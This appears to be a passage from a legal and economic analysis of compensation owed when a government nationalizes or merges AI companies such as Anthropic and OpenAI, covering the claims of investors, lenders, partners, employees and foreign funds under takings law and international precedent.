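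The court did not decide whether to restore the bonds. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal, and UBS appealed too. UBS said it expected no liability and had set aside no money, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Says It Should Face No Liability on Credit Suisse AT1 Ruling* (2025). If the bondholders win, they may be owed up to five and a half times the price of the whole bank. Global Relay's *Cross-border legal implications of recent rulings* points out it is unclear whether the state or UBS would owe this money, and how much the bonds were worth just before the merger.

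Two rulings in 2026 went against the bondholders. Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reported that in March the Federal Supreme Court refused to let three of them see confidential discussions between FINMA and UBS. In July the Second Circuit, an American appeals court, ruled in *Creditincome Limited v. The Swiss Confederation* (2026) that other bondholders could not sue Switzerland in the United States. It assumed their allegations were true, including that Swiss officials had told Credit Suisse the merger was "not optional", but ruled that Switzerland was immune because such orders are acts of a government. Switzerland won at home on a different basis, because the Swiss court found it had only mediated.

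In October 2026 the Federal Supreme Court also upheld the government's decision to cut or cancel bonuses for senior Credit Suisse managers, according to *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). The ruling overturned a lower court's decision and may be a good sign for FINMA, but a bonus is a weaker claim than a bond that an investor has paid for. The main bond case was still pending on October 22, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

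### Correcting the terms later

The Swiss government completed its deal in a weekend by leaving the hardest questions to the courts. A government that wanted to merge A, B and C quickly would also have to set the terms before it could value the companies reliably, but it could make those terms easier to correct.

One method is to hold back some of the new shares. Suppose C's parent receives 6.7 percent of the merged entity at first, and an independent trustee holds another 10 percent that the parent would otherwise get. If experts later find that C was worth the full $0.5 trillion on the day of the merger, the trustee gives the parent all of the held shares. If they find that C was worth $0.2 trillion, the correct fractions are 55.6 percent for A's owners, 37 percent for B's and 7.4 percent for C's parent. The trustee can reach these fractions by giving 5.6 percentage points to A's owners,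 3.7 to B's and 0.7 to C's parent.

This correction requires no cash, and it stays accurate if the merged entity's value changes in the meantime, because the value of the shares owed to A's owners changes in proportion. The government would need to decide who votes the trustee's shares. It should also set one deadline and hold one proceeding for all owners, so that nobody loses a claim by filing in the wrong court.

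Holding back shares cannot help if the merger destroys value, because every group then holds shares worth less than what it gave up. Only money from outside can cover that loss. If the government issued certificates like Conrail's and the merged entity was worth $2.5 trillion instead of $3 trillion, taxpayers would owe the owners $0.5 trillion.

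## The claims of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other business partners

Once the government has set a price for each company, it has to divide the money among everyone with a claim on that company. Many of the largest claims on Anthropic and OpenAI belong to strategic investors. Amazon, for example, owns shares in Anthropic, has lent it money, rents it chips, resells its models and sells competing models of its own.

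A strategic investor's commercial contracts may entitle it to payments, computing power or the use of a model. The investor could receive full payment for its shares in a takeover and nothing for its contracts, so officials would have to value its shares, notes and contracts separately.

### Who holds what

Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic's existing shares and Google owns 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026), which took the figures from the final prospectus. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion. At the offering price of $83, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. These nonvoting Class N shares have the same financial rights as the shares Anthropic sold to the public, so the government should pay the same price for both.

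Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in a $26 billion private sale at the offering price. The other buyers were Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which supply chips or cloud computing. Google's agreement also capped its stake. If the purchase had exceeded the cap, Google would have put the excess into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), published shortly before the final figures.

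Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent for chips. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "breach period" under the contract. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. A $10 billion note would grow to about $15.6 billion in five years at 9 percent, or $19 billion at 13 percent. Broadcom's claim on the day of a takeover would depend on how much rent had come due by then, and could be far below $42 billion.

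OpenAI is private, so its ownership is harder to establish. In its accounts for the year to June 2026, Microsoft put its stake at about 25 percent, counting its investment as if it had become ordinary shares. SoftBank said in *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) that it would own about 13 percent after investing $64.6 billion in total. In the funding round that closed in March, Nvidia invested $30 billion and Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion. However, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) that $35 billion of Amazon's money depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

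A supposed list of OpenAI's shareholders that circulated online gives Nvidia 3.47 percent and Amazon 4.66 percent, according to Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure*. Nvidia's figure is plausible, since $30 billion is about 3.5 percent of $852 billion, but Amazon's is implausible, because $15 billion would have bought about 1.8 percent and the full $50 billion about 5.9 percent. The VC Corner points out that the document is labeled "estimated/reconstructed". A government should get the real list from OpenAI before it promises anyone money.

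The Anthropic stakes in the table are valued at $83 a share. The values of the OpenAI stakes are based on the company's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion, which may be too high for some classes of share.

| Company and holder | Shares | Notes | Main contracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Amazon | 14.6%, about $161 billion | Convertible into about $128 billion of further shares | Sells Anthropic at least $110 billion of computing by April 2036; resells its models |
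| Anthropic: Google | 13.4%, about $147 billion | None reported | Sells Anthropic at least $121 billion of computing by July 2033; resells its models |
| Anthropic: Broadcom | Part of the $26 billion private sale | Up to $42 billion | Leases chips to Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | About 25%, or $312 billion | None reported | Model license to 2032; revenue share to 2030; $250 billion of cloud sales |
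| OpenAI: SoftBank | About 13%, or $162 billion | None reported | None reported |
| OpenAI: Amazon | About 2%, or $22 billion, if it has paid only $15 billion | None reported | Plans to supply 2 gigawatts of its own chips |
| OpenAI: Nvidia | About 3.5%, or $44 billion | None reported | Supplies chips |

Some investors have promised money that they have not yet paid. In April 2026 Google committed $10 billion to Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic met certain milestones, according to Nolan (2026). If the government took over Anthropic and Google withdrew, the government would have to find that $30 billion elsewhere. Similarly, OpenAI could lose the $35 billion Amazon has promised if it is nationalized before it lists on a stock exchange. Google or Amazon could claim compensation for losing the right to invest only if that right would have let them buy shares below market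 value.

### The order of payment

If the government buys all of company A's shares, the lenders keep their claims on A. Many loan contracts let the lender demand immediate repayment when the borrower's ownership changes, so the government should have cash ready for these debts as well as for the shares.

The order of payment matters more if the government takes A's assets and pays the company. A lender with collateral has first claim on whatever secures its loan. Other lenders and suppliers come next and normally share equally. Shareholders get what remains, with any preferred shareholders paid before ordinary ones.

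Suppose the government takes A's chips, buildings and models for $150 billion, and A has no other cash. A owes $40 billion on notes to its suppliers and $6 billion on convertible notes, none of them backed by collateral. It has also promised to buy $200 billion of cloud computing that it can no longer use. The cloud companies find other customers at lower prices and claim $80 billion for the difference. A pays all $126 billion of these debts and has $24 billion left, or about $2.18 for each of its 11 billion existing shares.

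The cloud companies might instead claim the whole $200 billion. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon and Google require payment "regardless of actual usage", and courts have often enforced such terms strictly. A would then owe $246 billion and could pay about 61 cents on the dollar, leaving nothing for shareholders. A partner with half of the cloud contracts and a tenth of A's shares would prefer this, because it would collect $61 billion instead of about $42 billion. Congress could limit suppliers' claims to what they lose after finding new customers, but it might then have to compensate the suppliers for the rights it took away.

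The preferred shares Anthropic sold in May carried the usual right to a refund ahead of ordinary shareholders, according to Forge Global. Holders could take either their money back or the same payment as an ordinary share. Such rights normally end when a company lists its shares, so they matter more at OpenAI. According to Japan IR, SoftBank's new OpenAI shares are preferred and will become ordinary shares when the company lists. If they carry the usual right to a refund, SoftBank's latest $30 billion would be safe even if OpenAI's value fell to $400 billion, whereas the same investment in ordinary shares would be worth about $14 billion.

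Microsoft's rights in a sale of OpenAI's assets differ from its percentage of the shares, so it does not simply record 25 percent of OpenAI's losses in its accounts. At a price of $1.25 trillion, such terms would probably make little difference, because every investor would receive more by taking its percentage of the price. If a court valued the company at $125 billion, the terms could determine which investors are paid at all.

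### Convertible notes

If the sum lent on a convertible note is F and the conversion price is K, the holder can take F / K shares instead of repayment. At a share price of P, those shares are worth F × P / K, which is more than F whenever P is greater than K.

Suppose Amazon had lent $1 billion on a note convertible at $2 a share. It could convert the note into 500 million shares, worth $41.5 billion at $83 each. If the conversion price were $5, it would get 200 million shares, worth $16.6 billion. The table shows what a holder would choose to receive at different levels of compensation.

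| Compensation per share | $1 billion note convertible at $2 | $1 billion note convertible at $5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $83 | $41.5 billion in shares | $16.6 billion in shares |
| $40 | $20 billion in shares | $8 billion in shares |
| $10 | $5 billion in shares | $2 billion in shares |
| $4 | $2 billion in shares | $1 billion repaid |
| $1 | $1 billion repaid | $1 billion repaid |

The holder of the first note prefers repayment to conversion only if the government pays less than $2 a share, and the holder of the second only if it pays less than $5. Unpaid interest can raise these limits. If the first holder could claim $1.2 billion in cash but still convert only the original $1 billion, it would prefer repayment at any price below $2.40 a share.

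By Cape Fear Advisors' figures, Amazon's actual notes convert into about 1.84 billion shares at an average price of about $3.37. Amazon would prefer repayment only if the government valued all of Anthropic at about $60 billion or less on the widest share count, which is about 4 percent of its value at the offering. Senator Sanders's tax would halve the value of each share, but the notes would still be worth about 12 times as much in shares as in cash. In the asset seizure above, however, shareholders received only $2.18 a share, so a lender with these terms would ask for repayment.

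Lichtenberg reports that converting the notes left after the offering would give Amazon another 1.54 billion shares and raise its stake to 23.6 percent. Amazon can convert them only while it owns no more than 12 percent of the company. It can waive this limit, but chose not to for the offering.

Officials could argue that the limit makes the notes ordinary debt. Amazon would reply that it can lift the limit itself, so a buyer would value the notes almost like shares. Its accounts support this argument. According to INDmoney, a brokerage, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes at $97.9 billion in June, far more than it had lent. Mowshowitz also considers the notes already converted in practice. A court would probably agree with Amazon, though it might deduct a little for the limit.

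Treating the notes as debt may benefit the other shareholders rather than the government. If the government had already agreed to pay $1.51 trillion for the whole company, repaying the remaining notes would use about $5 billion of that instead of $128 billion. The price for everyone else would rise from $83 to about $90 a share, which would give other shareholders a reason to argue that Amazon is only a lender. The law authorizing the takeover should specify how to treat convertible notes before it sets a total price.

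Anthropic blacked out several conversion prices in the contracts it published, according to Rijo. Officials would need the full contracts to repeat this calculation for each lender.

### Taking over a contract and ending it

A government takeover can make a commercial contract worthless even if nobody breaks it. Whether the government owes anything depends largely on two disputes from the First World War.

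In *Brooks-Scanlon*, the 1924 case about the unfinished ship, the government kept the customer's contract in force, benefited from the payments the customer had already made, and received the ship. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore held that the government had taken the contract and owed the customer the price that the contract could have sold for.

*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) reached the opposite result. Omnia had a contract to buy a large amount of steel plate from Allegheny Steel for less than the market price. The government requisitioned all the steel plate Allegheny would produce in the following year and ordered it not to supply Omnia. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, which it had ended without using, so Omnia could not recover its lost profits.

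The economic difference is small, since Omnia's loss was as real as the ship buyer's and the steel Omnia had ordered went to the government. The better justification for the rule is that a requisition can disrupt thousands of contracts between people who never deal with the government, and paying for all of them could make the requisition impossibly expensive.

Later decisions have narrowed *Omnia*. During the same war, the government requisitioned all the power that a company at Niagara Falls could produce and ordered it to use water that a paper mill had a right to draw. The mill had to close for most of 1918. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that the government had taken the mill's water and had to pay. The mill owned a right to use particular water, whereas Omnia had only a supplier's promise to deliver steel.

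Another exception may apply when the government sets out to end particular contracts. As part of its 2009 rescue of General Motors and Chrysler, the government allegedly required them to drop many of their dealers. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the dealers might have a claim if the government had coerced the carmakers. But the dealers also had to show that their contracts would have been worth something without the rescue. Partners of a financially healthy AI company could show this much more easily.

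### Cloud commitments

If the government buys A's shares and honors its cloud contracts, the suppliers have no claim. If A later stops paying, they can sue for breach of contract. Congress probably could not just cancel such a debt. In 1934 the Supreme Court held that Congress had violated the Fifth Amendment by canceling insurance policies the government had sold to soldiers.

The government might take over A's computing contracts without buying the company. Suppose A has a right to buy computing for $100 billion that would now cost $130 billion on the open market. Under *Brooks-Scanlon*, the government would owe A up to $30 billion, less a deduction because the savings arrive over several years. It would also have to pay the cloud company $100 billion as the computing is delivered.

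If the government instead seized the data center from the cloud company, it would owe that company for the building and machines. A's claim for its lost computing would depend on its contract. A lease of specific chips, such as Anthropic's lease from Broadcom, resembles the paper mill's right to particular water. A general promise of computing power, which the supplier can provide from any building, is more like Omnia's steel order, so A would probably get nothing for losing it.

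A ban on training new models would leave A with computing it no longer needed. *Omnia* would rule out compensation for that loss, and A would still have to pay under any contract that required payment regardless of use. The suppliers would lose money only if A failed or had a right to cancel. They could not expect compensation for lost renewals, because they had no contract for those.

### Microsoft's license and revenue share

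Microsoft's rights against OpenAI changed in April 2026. OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP* says Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft part of its revenue through 2030, up to a limit. The rate is still 20 percent, according to Quartz (2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) confirms that the payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

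If a government bought OpenAI's shares, the company would still have these duties. Suppose Microsoft uses models that would cost $8 billion a year to buy elsewhere. Over six years the license would save it $48 billion, worth about $35 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent. The license would also lower the price of OpenAI's shares, since OpenAI gives up the same revenue. If officials ignored the license when pricing the company and later paid Microsoft to cancel it, they would pay for the same rights twice.

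The government might want to end Microsoft's license so that a powerful model stays secret. If officials seized copies of the model from Microsoft's servers, Microsoft would have a good argument for compensation, because they would be taking property it was entitled to use. A general ban on selling the model would fall under *Omnia*, since the government would neither use the license nor single it out. If the government ordered OpenAI to stop supplying Microsoft, the case would resemble that of the car dealers, and the result would be hard to predict.

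The revenue share is fairly easy to value because it is capped. Particle News, a news aggregator, put the cap at $38 billion. If the 20 percent share applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, and revenue stayed at the third-quarter level of $10 billion, Microsoft would receive $2 billion a quarter and about $34 billion by the end of 2030. Revenue growth would bring the payments forward but could add no more than $4 billion to the total. Disagreement about whether advanced AI will arrive could therefore change the valuation of Microsoft's shares in OpenAI by hundreds of billions of dollars while hardly affecting that of its revenue share.

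If the government seized OpenAI's models and sold the same services itself, Microsoft could argue that officials had taken the business that owed Microsoft a fifth of its revenue. Suppliers to a Navy boatbuilder won a similar argument in *Armstrong*, but they had liens on the boats. Microsoft would need to show that its contract gave it a comparable right in OpenAI's models or income. Otherwise, it would have only a claim against a company that no longer had any revenue.

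OpenAI has also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about 11 percent, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. If Microsoft kept a fifth of the $250 billion as profit, the contract would be worth at most $50 billion to it, about a sixth of the value of its stake in OpenAI.

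### Resale rights

Many of Anthropic's customers buy its models through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which collect the money and keep a fee. These sales made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue, or roughly $15 billion, in the first nine months of 2026.

If the government bought the company and kept selling to the public, it would probably want to keep the cloud companies' resale contracts, at least at first, because replacing them would mean finding another way to bill thousands of businesses. If it instead reserved the models for defense work, the cloud companies would lose their fees. They would have little chance of compensation under *Omnia*, because the government would be closing the business and would have no use for the contracts.

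The same contracts could make it cheaper for the government to copy A's business. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners can see its prices and sales terms. If the government seized such records about A from a cloud company, it could approach A's customers directly. If the records contained A's trade secrets, A would have a claim for them even though the government took them from the cloud company.

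### Partners that gain from a takeover

Strategic investors may profit from a takeover that ordinary shareholders oppose. Suppose the government pays full price for A and stops selling A's models to the public. Google would receive cash for its shares in A, and some of A's customers would switch to Gemini, Google's model. If that raised the value of Google's AI business by $50 billion, Google could keep both the cash and the gain.

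The government could not easily deduct this gain from the compensation it owes. In 1897 the Supreme Court allowed deductions when the government takes part of someone's land for a project that raises the value of the rest. But shares in A and a separate AI business are not parts of one property. The rule that denies suppliers compensation for indirect losses also makes it hard to charge rivals for indirect gains. A tax on unusually high profits across the industry would be a safer way to recover the money.

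Suppliers could also gain, because a $250 billion promise from a company that loses money is risky and Treasury backing would make payment close to certain. If lenders had expected OpenAI to pay only 80 percent of what it owed, state ownership could add up to $50 billion to the value of its cloud contracts. But a merged entity might train one model where A, B and C had trained three. It would still have to honor existing contracts, but once those contracts ended it would need less computing and could bargain harder as the largest customer.

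Investing in several companies also changes what a partner wants from a forced merger. A firm with 10 percent of both A and B does not care how their owners divide the merged entity between them. If C's parent owned 10 percent of A, roughly Google's fully diluted stake in Anthropic, it would end up with 21.7 percent of the merged entity (16.7 percent for C and 5 percent for its part of A). It would still have a strong reason to exaggerate C's value. In the earlier example, overstating C by $0.3 trillion gained the parent $0.25 trillion, and its stake in A would reduce that gain by only $15 billion.

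Officials would need technical help from these same firms, since few others know how to run A's computers or could estimate what a rival model is worth. Officials should therefore use valuers with no stake in any of the companies and ask every adviser to disclose its shares, loans and contracts.

### Employees' shares and the OpenAI Foundation

Employees should receive the same price as anyone else for shares they already own. Shares they have not yet earned are harder to price because they depend on staying in the job. Private buyers often replace them with a promise of cash on the same schedule. If a researcher at A was due 1,000 shares over four years and the price was $100, the government could promise $25,000 a year. Paying the $100,000 at once would remove a reason to stay, while canceling the shares without payment would probably lead to resignations and lawsuits. The law should also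 protect employees if the new managers dismiss them before they have earned their shares. Anthropic's special voting stock for employees has no claim on money, so they would probably receive nothing for losing it.

The Takings Clause protects charities as well as private investors, so the government could not refuse to pay the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation for its $325 billion stake by arguing that the money already served the public. A cash payment of this size would give the Foundation one of the largest charitable endowments in the world, which it would have to use for its stated purpose.

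The Foundation also has a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion when it created this right in October 2025, so the right would pay off only if the company were worth around $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares. Advanced AI could make OpenAI that valuable. Nationalization would end this chance, and the Foundation could ask to be compensated for what the right was worth at the time. A court that compensated other investors for the possibility of advanced AI would have little reason not to compensate the Foundation for this right.

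## Foreign investors and takeovers outside the United States

Foreign investors own parts of OpenAI and Anthropic, and treaties give some of them rights against the United States that American shareholders lack. A takeover in another country would follow that country's law, and several legal systems let the state pay less than market value.

### The main foreign holders

The largest published foreign stake belongs to SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that owns about 13 percent of OpenAI. SoftBank made its latest investment, of $30 billion, through its Vision Fund 2. Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* reports that at the end of September 2026, before paying the last $10 billion, SoftBank had invested $54.6 billion and valued its stake at $99.6 billion. It has also raised a $10 billion loan linked to the value of its OpenAI shares.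 If that value falls far enough, the borrower must add cash or repay early. SoftBank could therefore need money urgently if the threat of a takeover lowered OpenAI's value years before a court awarded compensation.

GIC, one of Singapore's two state investment companies, put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three funding rounds. The stake was worth about $15 billion at the offering price, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) put the stake at about 1 percent of the company, which matches the fully diluted count.

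Other foreign holders are known by name, but the sizes of their stakes are unpublished. Singapore's other state investor, Temasek, joined Anthropic's May 2026 round along with Abu Dhabi's MGX and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix, according to GIC (2026). Zawya reported that the Qatar Investment Authority joined the same three rounds as GIC. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, singled out MGX's gains from the offering.

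### Foreigners in American courts

Foreign investors can rely on the Takings Clause too. During the First World War, the government requisitioned two ships that American yards were building for the Russian Volunteer Fleet, a Russian company. In 1931 the Supreme Court held that the company had the same right to just compensation as an American, even though the United States did not recognize Russia's government. A statute lets foreigners sue in the Court of Federal Claims if their own country allows Americans to sue its government.

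State-owned funds are less certain to be compensated, because the Takings Clause protects "private property". The Supreme Court has read those words to include property that American states and cities own, but it has not decided whether they include a foreign government's shares. If they don't, a fund such as GIC or MGX would need a treaty or an act of Congress that grants compensation.

SoftBank would have little use for a treaty if the U.S. government bought OpenAI at its market price. Treaties matter more when American law would entitle investors to too little compensation, or none.

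### "Prompt, adequate and effective"

In 1938 US Secretary of State Cordell Hull told Mexico, which had been redistributing American-owned farmland, that a government may take foreigners' property only if it makes "prompt, adequate and effective" payment. Prompt means without undue delay, adequate means full market value, and effective means in money the owner can convert and take abroad. Mexico replied that international law did not require this for a general land reform. Mexico also nationalized its oil industry that year, and the American companies eventually received about $24 million, a small fraction of what they had claimed.

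Many newly independent countries preferred a looser standard. A 1962 resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for "appropriate compensation" in accordance with national and international law. The United States voted for that resolution but against a second one in 1974, which went further and let the state taking the property consider whatever circumstances it thought relevant.

"Appropriate" compensation can be substantial. When Kuwait ended the American company Aminoil's oil concession in 1977, arbitrators applied this standard and awarded about $180 million, including interest and an allowance for inflation. But they based the sum on the moderate return both sides had come to expect rather than the most the oil might have earned. An AI company's owners could lose a great deal under that approach, because a state could argue that a reasonable return excludes the enormous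 profits of the advanced-AI scenario. Most modern investment treaties avoid this dispute by adopting Hull's standard and defining adequate payment as fair market value.

### The Chorzów Factory principle

In 1922, Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów, violating a treaty with Germany. In 1928, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that Poland had to restore the situation that would probably have existed without the illegal takeover. If Poland could not return the factory, it had to pay what the factory was worth. Germany and Poland settled before the court fixed an amount.

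The court distinguished this from a lawful taking, for which a state normally owes the property's value on the day of the taking, plus interest. Some later tribunals have let victims of an unlawful taking claim the value on the day of the award if it is higher. In the case of Yukos, an oil company that Russia had dismantled, arbitrators estimated the shareholders' loss at about $22 billion using a 2004 valuation date and $67 billion using a 2014 one. They chose the later date, deducted a quarter for the shareholders' misconduct, and awarded $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay.

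This choice of dates could be very valuable to AI investors. Suppose a foreign fund's 1 percent stake in company A is worth $15 billion when the government takes it. Without the taking, the stake would have been worth either $45 billion or $5 billion by the date of the award, with equal probability. If the taking was lawful, the fund receives $15 billion plus interest. If it was unlawful and the fund may choose the higher value, it receives either $45 billion or $15 billion, an average of $30 billion. However, a tribunal would have to estimate what A would have been worth without the takeover, and it could not use B's share price as a guide if the government had taken B too.

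### Which treaties cover these investors

The United States has about 40 bilateral investment treaties in force, but none with Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Qatar or the United Arab Emirates. Singapore and South Korea do have free trade agreements with the United States, and the investment chapters in those agreements let investors bring claims themselves.

Japan has only its 1953 Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation with the United States. It requires prompt payment of "just compensation" that represents the full equivalent of the property, and a protocol extends this protection to interests that Japanese companies hold indirectly. The protocol would help SoftBank if the fund holding its OpenAI shares is not a Japanese company. But SoftBank could not take a treaty claim to an international tribunal itself. Japan would have to sue the United States at the International Court of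 Justice, normally after SoftBank had tried the American courts.

In the closest precedent, the mayor of Palermo requisitioned a factory belonging to the American company Raytheon in 1968, and the United States later sued Italy under a similar treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected the claim in 1989, 21 years after the requisition. Japan might also prefer not to sue the United States, its main military ally, and either country can end their 1953 treaty with a year's notice.

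| Investor | Published stake | Treaty protection | Where it could seek payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SoftBank (Japan) | About 13% of OpenAI | 1953 friendship treaty | American courts; Japan could also sue |
| GIC (Singapore) | About 1% of Anthropic | Free trade agreement, in force since 2004 | American courts or arbitration |
| Temasek (Singapore) | None | Same agreement | American courts or arbitration |
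| Samsung, SK hynix (South Korea) | None | Free trade agreement, in force since 2012 | American courts or arbitration |
| MGX (Abu Dhabi), Qatar Investment Authority | None | None | American courts |

### Bringing a treaty claim

Suppose the United States takes A and pays a Singaporean state fund $7.5 billion for its $15 billion stake. The fund first has to prove its nationality. A company formed in Singapore qualifies, and so does an investor the state owns. Holding companies can complicate the proof. Zinner reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, bought its Anthropic shares through a subsidiary, TSMC Partners. That subsidiary is a British Virgin Islands company, so it would not count as Taiwanese under a treaty that defines nationality only by where a company was formed.

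The fund must next show that the agreement covers its investment and the government's act. Shares clearly count as an investment. If the government took only the controlling shares in A or A's assets, the fund's claim would be harder to win, because the United States maintains that shareholders cannot use these agreements to recover losses suffered only through the company. Tribunals under other treaties have often allowed such claims.

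The fund then gives 90 days' notice and must file within three years of learning of its loss. It also has to give up any lawsuit in American courts for damages over the same act. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and the two sides try to agree on a third. The tribunal can award money and interest. It can also order the return of the shares, but the government may pay their value instead.

If the tribunal belongs to ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center, the loser can ask a special committee to annul the award, but only on narrow grounds such as corruption or a serious breach of procedure. Courts in more than 150 countries must then treat the award as a final judgment, but they cannot seize embassies, warships or most other property a state uses for public purposes. Enforcement against the United States is untested because, through 2025, it had never lost such a case.

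Arbitration would not help much against a ban on training new models, because under the agreements with Singapore and South Korea, tribunals must weigh the same three factors as *Penn Central* when deciding whether a regulation amounts to a taking. The agreements are more useful for valuing shares after an outright seizure, since they exclude any change in value caused by investors learning of the taking early. American courts have no equally clear rule for shares.

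### National security as a defense

A government taking over AI companies would almost certainly cite national security, and that defense could defeat a treaty claim even where the Takings Clause would require payment. The agreements with Singapore and South Korea both let a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security. In the Korean agreement, a footnote requires the tribunal to accept this defense whenever a government raises it. A tribunal hearing a claim under the Singapore agreement might still ask whether the government was acting in good faith.

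India relied on a security clause to defend against a claim by the Mauritian shareholders of Devas, a company that had leased satellite capacity from a state-owned firm. India canceled the lease in 2011, partly to reserve the radio spectrum for its armed forces. The arbitrators accepted the defense for 60 percent of the spectrum and held India liable only for the remaining 40 percent. A similar division would cut a $15 billion claim over A's shares to $6 billion.

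The fund should therefore think carefully before giving up its lawsuit in American courts. Those courts apply no general security exception to seizures, so they would usually be the safer choice if they accepted that the Takings Clause covers the fund. Arbitration would become more attractive if Congress barred foreign owners from suing in American courts.

### Britain's formula for aircraft and shipbuilding

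The European Convention on Human Rights protects property but does not always require compensation at full market value. The leading case is *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), which arose when Britain nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977. The government paid the average value of the shares over the six months ending on February 28, 1974, the day of the election that brought Labour to power. For companies without listed shares, valuers estimated what the shares would have sold for on the stock exchange in those months.

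The early dates kept the threat of nationalization from affecting the price, but they also left out three years of growth and inflation. British consumer prices rose by more than 70 percent between the end of the valuation period and the takeover, and the government did not adjust the compensation. It also paid no premium for controlling stakes. Sir William Lithgow and other former owners complained that they had received far less than their companies were worth.

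The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the British owners. Compensation had to be reasonably related to the property's value, but economic reform or social justice could justify paying less than the full market price. The court would overrule a national parliament's choice only if that choice was manifestly without reasonable foundation. It also held that the convention's reference to international law protects only foreigners, so a British owner could not demand Hull's standard.

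A British-style formula would be much harsher on a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Suppose A's value followed Anthropic's, rising from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November. A formula based on the February value would pay about a quarter of what A was worth in November. The European court might find that amount not reasonably related to A's value, but *Lithgow* sets no minimum percentage.

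Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so this law could matter for a division such as C. If Britain seized C's British business, its American parent could claim the protection for foreigners that Lithgow could not claim.

### Northern Rock

Britain paid even less for Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that suffered a run in September 2007. The Bank of England lent it about £25 billion, and the government nationalized it in February 2008. The shares had last traded at 90 pence, which made them worth about £380 million in total.

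Parliament required the valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn its support and would provide no more except on ordinary market terms. The valuer also had to assume that the bank was no longer a going concern and had entered administration, a British insolvency procedure. On those assumptions the shares were worth nothing, so shareholders received nothing. Two hedge funds and some small shareholders argued that the bank had more assets than debts and that the state was profiting from a temporary shortage of cash. British courts rejected their case, and in *SRM Global Master Fund LP v. United Kingdom* (2012) the European Court of Human Rights dismissed their application. The European court accepted that shareholders should not profit from value that existed only because of public support.

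The Northern Rock rule would not reduce A's price if A had received no public support. It could wipe out B's owners if B depended on a $100 billion government loan to pay for its data centers and no private lender would replace that loan. The hard case is a company that could have borrowed privately at a higher interest rate. The valuer should then deduct the extra interest, but assuming that the company had already failed would reduce its value to almost nothing. AIG's shareholders lost in the American trial court for a similar reason, although the judge there examined what would actually have happened without the loan, whereas Parliament told Northern Rock's valuer what to assume.

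### The French nationalizations of 1982

French judges were stricter. After François Mitterrand became president in 1981, his government set out to nationalize five large industrial groups, 39 banks and two finance companies. For listed companies, the first law based compensation half on the average share price from 1978 to 1980, a quarter on net assets, and a quarter on ten times average annual profits.

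On January 16, 1982, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, allowed the nationalizations but found the compensation too low. The French constitution incorporates the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which requires "just" compensation in advance. The Council objected that the averages ignored inflation after 1980 and that the formula left out the profits and assets of subsidiaries. The law also deprived shareholders of their 1981 dividends.

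Parliament passed a new law within a month. For listed shares, the law used the highest monthly average price between October 1980 and March 1981, plus 14 percent. This was more generous to most French owners. It would still badly underpay the owners of a fast-growing AI company, because the price window closed more than ten months before the law took effect. If A's value followed Anthropic's, a window ending about ten months before a takeover in December 2026 would give $380 billion plus 14 percent, or about $430 billion. The Council had objected to outdated prices, which suggests that it would reject such a result.

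Some other constitutions leave legislators more freedom. Germany's constitution requires compensation to strike a fair balance between the interests of the public and the owner, which can justify paying less than market value. Canada's constitution contains no right to compensation. Canadian courts presume that a law taking property requires compensation, but Parliament can deny it if the law says so clearly.

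### A takeover by several states

Suppose the United States, Britain and Japan create an international body to own the entity formed by merging A, B and C. Of the $3 trillion compensation, the United States agrees to pay $1.8 trillion, and Britain and Japan agree to pay $0.6 trillion each. If American law transferred the shares and Britain then failed to pay, the former owners could still demand the full $3 trillion from the United States, because the agreement among the three governments would not bind the owners. American officials should therefore collect Britain's and Japan's contributions before the transfer.

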